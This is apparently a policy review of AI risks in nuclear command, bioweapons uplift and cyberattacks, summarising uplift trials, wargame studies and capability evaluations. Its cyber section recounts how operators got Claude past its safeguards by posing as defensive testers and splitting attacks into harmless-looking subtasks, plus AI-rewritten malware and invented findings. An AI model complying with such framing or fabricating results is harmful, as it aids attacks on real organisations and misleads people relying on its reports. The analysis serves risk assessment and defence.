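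*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a newer experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline, which is a concern for using AI to advise a president who has only minutes to act.

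These experiments don't show that AI would start a nuclear war. Twenty-one games is a small number, and the designer's rules and options affect what the models choose. No one dies in a simulation, and a model may simply play to win. Neither experiment tested AI as an adviser, which is its more realistic role. Neither had people play the same games, so the models may have been no more aggressive than human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, using an imagined crisis between the United States and China. National security experts and models broadly agreed but differed considerably in their specific choices.

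The results are a good reason to test any model that might advise on a crisis, and to retest each new version. A model that gives calm advice in ordinary conversation may not do so under a deadline.

### Lessons from the nuclear age

Much of the March 2026 memo is about what AI policy can learn from nuclear arms control. Ankit Panda's background paper starts with the materials each technology needs. In practice, only uranium and plutonium can fuel a bomb, and inspectors know roughly how much of each is cause for concern. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but nobody knows how much it takes to make a dangerous system, because data and training methods matter too. Private companies also own most of the computing power, whereas governments have always controlled the material in weapons programs.

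Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. Panda thinks a similar bargain for AI would be very hard to find. Workshop participants likewise doubted that governments could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and preferred smaller steps such as agreed red lines and shared testing practices.

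Panda's history also contains a warning about secrecy. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about what the traces showed. President Truman apparently continued to doubt that the Soviets had the bomb. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to collect, so rivals might take longer to learn of one, or might suspect one that hadn't happened.

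The nuclear lessons about people apply best to AI. Panda attributes the Cuban Missile Crisis largely to misperception, poor communication and badly run organizations, all of which could affect AI too. The United States screens the people who handle its nuclear weapons for reliability, and Panda would extend this screening to people who run powerful military AI.

The workshop also considered how AI could reduce nuclear danger by predicting when parts will fail, finding flaws in software before an enemy does, and helping inspectors verify treaties. After an attack, AI could find working routes for orders, including an order to stop fighting. Long suggests that AI could help prevent errors like those of 2007, when the US Air Force unknowingly flew nuclear-armed missiles across the country.

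FAS supports such uses but wants "firebreaks" so that a tool approved for one job can't be used for a riskier one without new tests and a new decision. For example, software that predicts which missiles will fail could be extended to find replacements when one fails during a war. Long describes a system of this kind that would redesign an attack as it unfolded. Such a system might let a country keep fewer weapons, but Long places it among the riskiest uses if the AI could act on its own.

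### Promises of human control

The Pentagon has not rushed to put AI into its nuclear forces. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to use AI at the critical decision points in NC3. In June, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on cybersecurity for NC3 continued. The lack of urgency leaves time to write the guidance that the first workshop found missing. In March, FAS was still asking for explicit limits and a special testing regime. The White House has ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, but the update is about autonomous weapons and may do little to settle how the military should judge AI used for warning or advice.

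The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that people should control nuclear weapons. Russia has not, though Wolfsthal sees signs that its officials think similarly. China made its commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step.

It is also nonbinding, and neither side defined "control". Giving a president two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would arguably satisfy it. Shanahan points out that even a general promise can be hard to keep in the final text of a document. The State Department's draft declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

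At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

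Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since even an officer who spends ten seconds approving a target is involved. Taken literally, the promise might also rule out automatic defenses that both navies would want to keep, so each government will probably interpret it to suit itself. The 2024 statement is still more useful because it at least names the decision that people must control.

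The incident channel may matter more than either promise. Sara Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares it in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up. The centers exchange messages around the clock, and they work because each government reports on its own weapons. An AI incident might begin inside a private company, and Al-Sayed warns that the American government might not know about it unless the company chose to report it.

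If a warning system showed missiles that didn't exist, officers would need to reach their counterparts within minutes and have some reason to believe them. The planned military memorandum addresses that need more directly than the AI channel does, and it would be useful whether the false warning came from a language model or a training tape.

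## AI and biological weapons

Biology has no equivalent of the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, all of them multiply, and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment for growing them. Biological weapons have stayed rare partly because few people want them and partly because they are hard to make. The main question about AI is how much easier it makes them to produce.

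FAS and FLI raised this question at their biology workshop in June 2025. The guests included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, and specialists from universities and companies. FAS reports in its memo on the workshop that AI both spreads biological knowledge to more people and extends what experts can do, that testing has not kept up with AI systems, and that several layers of defense could reduce the risk now.

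Participants agreed less than this suggests. Some worried mainly about novices and others about experts, while a third group doubted that anyone could say with confidence how much AI helps. FAS concedes that many of the most serious pathways to harm "remain speculative". It offers five policy options:

1. Set up a federal program that quickly and repeatedly tests how much AI helps people with biological tasks.
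2. Fund longer research on the same question, including cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies.
3. Strengthen the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Have AI developers match access to risk, with closer vetting and monitoring for the most sensitive capabilities.
5. Coordinate the federal agencies that share responsibility for the problem.

### Two kinds of uplift

Uplift is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI beyond what other tools already provide. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

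General chatbots may help novices by explaining concepts, planning work and suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, AI systems trained on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, mostly help experts, who can judge and use the designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, also considers scientists who use AI to move into a neighboring field. It predicts that specialists working in their own field will gain speed and breadth more than new competence.

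AI can multiply a person's chance of success and still add little danger if that chance was tiny to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance from one in a million to three in a million, and an expert team's from 10% to 15%. AI would then add as much risk by helping one such team as by helping 25,000 such novices. The 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, are also some reason to worry about experts.

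### Skill, materials and testing

An attacker with good instructions still has most of the work to do. Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and struggle to put it into words. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and acquiring them may attract attention. Biology is variable enough that a design that looks right on a screen can fail in practice, so the attacker has to test it, which takes time and risks an accident. In his background paper for the workshop, Chaudhry writes that most attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing and weaponizing pathogens was too complex.

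These obstacles may shrink. Cloud laboratories, where robots run experiments for remote customers, could replace some of the manual work. AI can also help with troubleshooting, which used to require an experienced colleague.

### What the trials measured

Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group AI and a similar group only the internet. Two large trials appeared in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), while Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices work in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report*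 (2026) describes a small trial from November.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack on paper | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Planning to acquire a weapon | Scores 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of digital biology problems | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without |
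| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Beam | Small group | Five hours of planning | No significant result |

Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison may favor the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one virology task AI gave no advantage, possibly because the organizers gave everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's help on that task would otherwise have come from finding the right source.

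In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how. The tasks modeled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The AI group could use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. It later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

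AI did help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

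The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now well over a year old. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

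The Beam trial addressed the narrower question of whether the new model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. This is a reasonable way to judge what one release adds. But every model in a long series could pass by being only slightly more helpful than the one before, even as the total uplift became large.

### Why a high virology score does not show uplift

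In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Such scores measure a model's knowledge, but uplift depends on what a person can do with that knowledge, so this is another case of the construct-validity problem. Many people nonetheless took the scores as evidence that a novice could now do an expert's work.

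Experts write the questions in terms a novice may not know. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognize a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. People with AI therefore requested materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model; a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in text.

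People also don't get everything they could from a model. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Better training or software could close that gap, so models' high scores are still a useful warning about what might come next. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risks, is moving from testing models' knowledge of biology to testing whether they expand harmful capabilities.

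### Design tools for experts

There is less evidence on design tools, because trials have mostly recruited novices. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could design fairly simple biological molecules but not a new virus. Part of that conclusion was out of date by September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. As a precaution, the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

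Such precautions are not universal. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. It rates tools by how much they could help with misuse and how easily people can obtain them. Several of the most worrying tools were free for anyone to download.

General models are starting to do the work of specialized tools. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Specialized models supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized tool, reported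 19%, but the experiments differed, so this is only a rough comparison. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

These results don't measure danger, because binding to a target is an early step in developing a drug, and a protein that binds may do nothing useful or harmful. But rules that treat chatbots and design tools as separate products will be harder to apply if one model can do both jobs.

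### How much AI adds today

Those who argue that AI adds little cite the laboratory trial and the poor record of amateur attackers. Those who disagree cite evidence from digital tasks and from experts, and how much models have improved since mid-2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, found that an OpenAI model from June 2026 scored higher on three of the four biology knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

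Anthropic's recent assessments give the second case some support. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same judgment three weeks later.

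Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on a demanding problem with Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without AI, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't have worked. The model was good at searching literature and analyzing data but often misjudged which details mattered and which ideas were new.

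Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious weakness, because a company under commercial pressure can always find reasons why a slightly higher score isn't high enough. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also noted that the judgment depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are slow, and Anthropic released four of these models between June and November.

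AI probably gave novices modest uplift in the laboratory in mid-2025, and nobody has published a trial of similar size with current models. Uplift for experts matters more but remains largely unmeasured. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running randomized trials about every six months and starting now to develop ways to test experts. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

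Even a clear result would leave the size of the danger uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. The increase in risk is smaller than the uplift, presumably because skill is only one obstacle.

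### Defensive uses

AI can also help detect outbreaks, design vaccines and drugs, and trace an attack to its source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for federal investment in all of these. AI is already being used to design proteins. In OpenAI's second experiment, 128 of 182 redesigned versions of small antibodies (70%) bound to their targets.

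Defenders, however, take longer to put a design to use, because a new drug has to pass safety trials before it can be mass-produced. Detecting attacks is also difficult. BioWatch, a federal program to detect biological attacks in American cities, raised false alarms over harmless natural microbes, and officials lost trust in it. AI might distinguish real threats from harmless background signals more reliably, but only if its developers have good data on what is normal in each city. These investments would be worthwhile even if AI-assisted attacks never came, since they would also help against natural epidemics.

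### Safeguards and DNA screening

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters over conversations. They also reserve some capabilities for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI similarly reserves its most sensitive biological capabilities for "trusted defenders".

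Filters also block legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because a refused attacker knows to look elsewhere. But a filter with many false positives would then mislead honest researchers too, which seems worse than refusing them.

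It is hard to say how well the filters work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The researchers call this striking, but it is weak evidence, since people may not mention a refusal and many of the questions were ordinary biology that a filter should let through. The limits are clearer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers can't recall one they later find to be dangerous.

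Companies that make synthetic DNA to order are another point of control, because a digital design has to become physical material before it can hurt anyone. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and may check who the customer is. Many firms do this voluntarily, and federal research funders have attached some requirements to their grants. In his background paper, Stephenson warns that AI may design harmful sequences that don't resemble any known threat. Companies would then have to predict what a sequence does, and checks on customers would matter more.

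The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make screening mandatory in the United States. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports maximum civil penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. In June, FAS described such efforts as "only just gathering steam in Congress".

### FAS's proposals of June 2026

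In February, FAS staff members Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) had welcomed the bill in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, arguing that the country lacked clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. Evans developed the argument in FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), published on 29 June, a month after the Nexus project closed. The paper supports the NSCEB's call for a single body responsible for biosecurity.

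Evans describes a cycle of "whoops then fix", in which the government waits for something to go wrong, then assigns the fix to whichever agency is convenient. Each agency then notices only the problems its existing powers can address. For example, safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health bind only institutions that receive federal money, so they don't cover a growing share of research. Another program controls a short list of deadly pathogens, which encourages scientists working with anything else to assume that security isn't their concern.

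The paper sets seven requirements for a new institution. The institution should identify dangers before choosing tools, consult several sectors, and oversee privately funded research and cloud laboratories as well as federal projects. It should also be able to create new kinds of rules, test them before wide use, ensure they are implemented, and update them regularly.

Evans's account of the problem is more convincing than the proposal for a new agency. Evans claims that such an agency would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades, but gives no evidence for that figure. Some of the delay may have come from disputes over cost and authority, which a new agency would also face. Evans also doesn't specify where the agency would sit or what legal powers it would have. Existing agencies could start testing and updating their rules before those decisions are made. Mandatory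 DNA screening needn't wait either, because the bill assigns it to the Commerce Department.

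## AI and cyberattacks

An AI system that can write and run code can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas someone who uses AI to design a harmful protein still has to make it in a laboratory. Researchers can also measure this ability fairly directly, by checking whether a model can break into a test network. The evidence is therefore better than it is for biology, and it has changed a great deal since FAS and FLI held their cyber workshop.

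### The July 2025 roundtable

The guests met at the National Press Club in Washington, after a dinner at which Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster spoke. One panel discussed what AI and cybersecurity specialists could learn from each other, and another discussed the largest future risks. A third was about protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it.

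According to the Federation of American Scientists memo of January 2026, participants broadly agreed that attackers had so far adopted AI gradually. Criminals still relied mainly on stolen passwords, deceptive emails (phishing) and publicly known software flaws, because these methods made plenty of money. One participant argued that rational criminals wouldn't build new tools while the old ones worked. Several participants expected defenders to use AI to repair software faster, which would push attackers toward deceiving people.

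AI agents worried the group more. At the time, the best agents could complete software tasks about an hour long with 50% reliability, and participants warned against treating this limit as evidence of safety.

Other findings were that AI companies protected their model weights more like start-ups than like guardians of a sensitive national technology, and that companies in general underinvest in security because they bear the whole cost while others share the benefits. Participants also doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests commercial models, had enough staff to explain frontier AI to the rest of the government.

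FAS offered eight policy options:

1. Give the government more technical staff and computing power to evaluate frontier models.
2. Prepare playbooks and exercises for cyber crises that involve AI agents.
3. Require developers to test models for cyber risks before release and disclose the results.
4. Fund defensive AI and help organizations adopt it.
5. Help state and local governments manage AI-related cyber risks.
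6. Set security standards for frontier developers and their model weights.
7. Use liability, insurance and government purchasing to reward good security.
8. Work with allies and rivals to prevent the most catastrophic scenarios.

### Where AI helps an attacker

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a series of stages. Stephenson's first background paper uses a seven-stage version from the defense company Lockheed Martin, but four broader stages are enough to show where AI saves effort.

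| Stage | What AI saves | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Time, by examining many organizations at once | People still choose whom to attack |
| Finding a flaw | Skill and time, by reading unfamiliar code | AI sometimes reports flaws that don't exist |
| Gaining entry | Skill and money, by adapting existing tools and writing deceptive messages | Repeated attempts are easy to notice |
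| Acting inside the network | Labor, by mapping systems and sorting stolen data | Defenders may detect the intruder and respond |

Attackers seem to have used AI mostly for preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

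In the second half of the period, more of the activity took place inside networks. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and these may not be typical.

Guru and colleagues add the components of this rating instead of multiplying them as in TVC. Multiplying would give a score of zero to an account that had produced working malware but had no known victim.

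### The campaign of September 2025

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a group that Anthropic caught two months after the roundtable. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

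The human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then did most of the work, largely with ordinary open-source security tools.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If each job took four hours of AI work and ten minutes of review, one person could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once.

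Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is probably a smaller one in hacking than in most jobs, because an attacker can check a password by trying it.

Anthropic did not name the victims and could see only how the group used Claude, so outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure. Even if the true share was much lower, the campaign was more than a gradual improvement on phishing. FAS published its memo two months after Anthropic's disclosure, but the memo doesn't mention the campaign and still describes attackers' use of AI as incremental.

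### How the method spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. This weakens a traditional defense, because attackers used to have to spend time and money getting around each new detection.

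Anthropic describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, started with one stolen developer credential and had full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, attackers broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

These cases undermine the roundtable's argument that criminals had little reason to build new tools, since criminals could use tools that other people had built and put online. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine software intended for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program,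 Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

Falling costs also change who is worth attacking. Suppose, hypothetically, that one attempt in 100 succeeds and each attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labor. A success then costs $500,000 on average, which makes sense only against a rich target. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, a success costs $5,000 on average, and a small dental practice may be worth attacking.

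### What the newest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

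The exact rate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and many of the others had expert estimates instead of measured times. But both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test was too easy to measure them properly.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds simulated company networks in which a model has to chain many steps. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest of these networks.

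| Simulated network | Security | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, with no deliberately planted route in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still a large advance since April, when AISI first reported that a model had completed The Last Ones.

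The capability-reliability gap gives victims only limited protection, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model breaks into a network in three attempts out of ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody notices them.

Current AI models are better at carrying out attacks than at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks but scored only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to break into fully hardened targets. The NCSC likewise finds that current AI-driven attacks are noisy and easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. An organization that watches its network closely therefore has a good chance of stopping them, but a five-hour attack could be over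 before anyone responds if alerts go unchecked during a weekend.

### Which judgments have aged badly

The roundtable's view that AI had changed attacks only gradually was defensible in July 2025 but is now out of date, as is the one-hour limit on agents. Stephenson wrote in his second background paper that people still had to supervise frontier models closely and correct their errors, but this was no longer true of the Chinese campaign two months later.

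Participants were right that AI would mostly strengthen familiar methods. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. None of the weaknesses behind the recent rise in attacks were new, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the incidents.

The prediction that attackers would turn from software flaws to deceiving people has little support so far. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves of the year among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, and the NCSC's examples of what AI now finds quickly, such as a forgotten access key, are technical. But the Russian group relied heavily on phishing, and the prediction may still come true if software becomes much harder to break into.

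### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Stephenson explains that it matters for policy because spreading AI quickly could make everyone safer if it favors defenders, but restricting access may be wiser if it favors attackers. One paper he cites concludes that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer.

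Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI favors attackers for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains why. An attacker's software either gets in or doesn't, and AI works well with such a clear signal of success. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked. They also have to act on live systems, where a mistake can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. This fits the roundtable's finding that compliance rules and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems hold back defensive AI more than technical limits do.

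The counterargument is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers do. The owner of a program has its code and can search it before release, and a fix removes the flaw for every user who installs it. By the time of the roundtable, Google's Big Sleep had found a new flaw that human auditors had missed, and in February 2026 Anthropic published work on finding unknown flaws. In October, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

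Searching for flaws before an attacker does helps a defender more if both would find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender's model finds 90. An attacker with the same model would mostly find those 90, which the defender would already have repaired. An attacker with an equally good but quite different model might find nine of the remaining ten, and one flaw may be enough for an attack.

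### The gap between a flaw and its repair

A software patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and publishing the patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as one of the methods criminals use.

Suppose a software company publishes a patch for a security flaw. Attackers need 10 days to learn how to exploit the flaw and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch, so the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the hospital's to 25, the hospital is exposed for 24 days, even though both sides are faster. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to install the patch within a day.

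AI can write the repair in minutes, but the hospital still has to check that it won't break other equipment and find a time to take systems offline. The many newly discovered flaws make this harder because each one adds a repair to test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organizations after the Zero Energy result to expose fewer systems to the internet and install repairs within hours. Many organizations can't work that fast, so removing unnecessary systems from the internet may help them more.

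AI therefore probably favors defenders where a supplier can update everyone's software automatically, as with web browsers and many cloud services, and attackers where each organization has to install updates itself or runs equipment too old to receive them. Hospitals and power companies often have equipment this old, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

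The record of 2026 is consistent with this. In early November, officials had seen a surge in repairs but no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements are compatible because the attackers used old weaknesses that organizations had never fixed. Finding new flaws first does not protect an organization that has left an access key in public view.

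### Reserving the strongest models for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Guru and colleagues write that the project also lets Anthropic study what its most capable model could do in an attack before wider release. A separate verification program gives security professionals access to capabilities that Anthropic blocks for other users. OpenAI offers trusted access for similar reasons and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

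The exclusive lead was short because, by 30 April, GPT-5.5 was available to everyone and AISI had found it comparable to Mythos (Willison, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. A company that holds back a model gives defenders little time if a competitor releases a similar one the same month.

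The public version of GPT-5.5 did have safeguards, and those in newer models are stronger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through. Monitoring accounts may catch some of those, but an attacker needs only some attempts to work.

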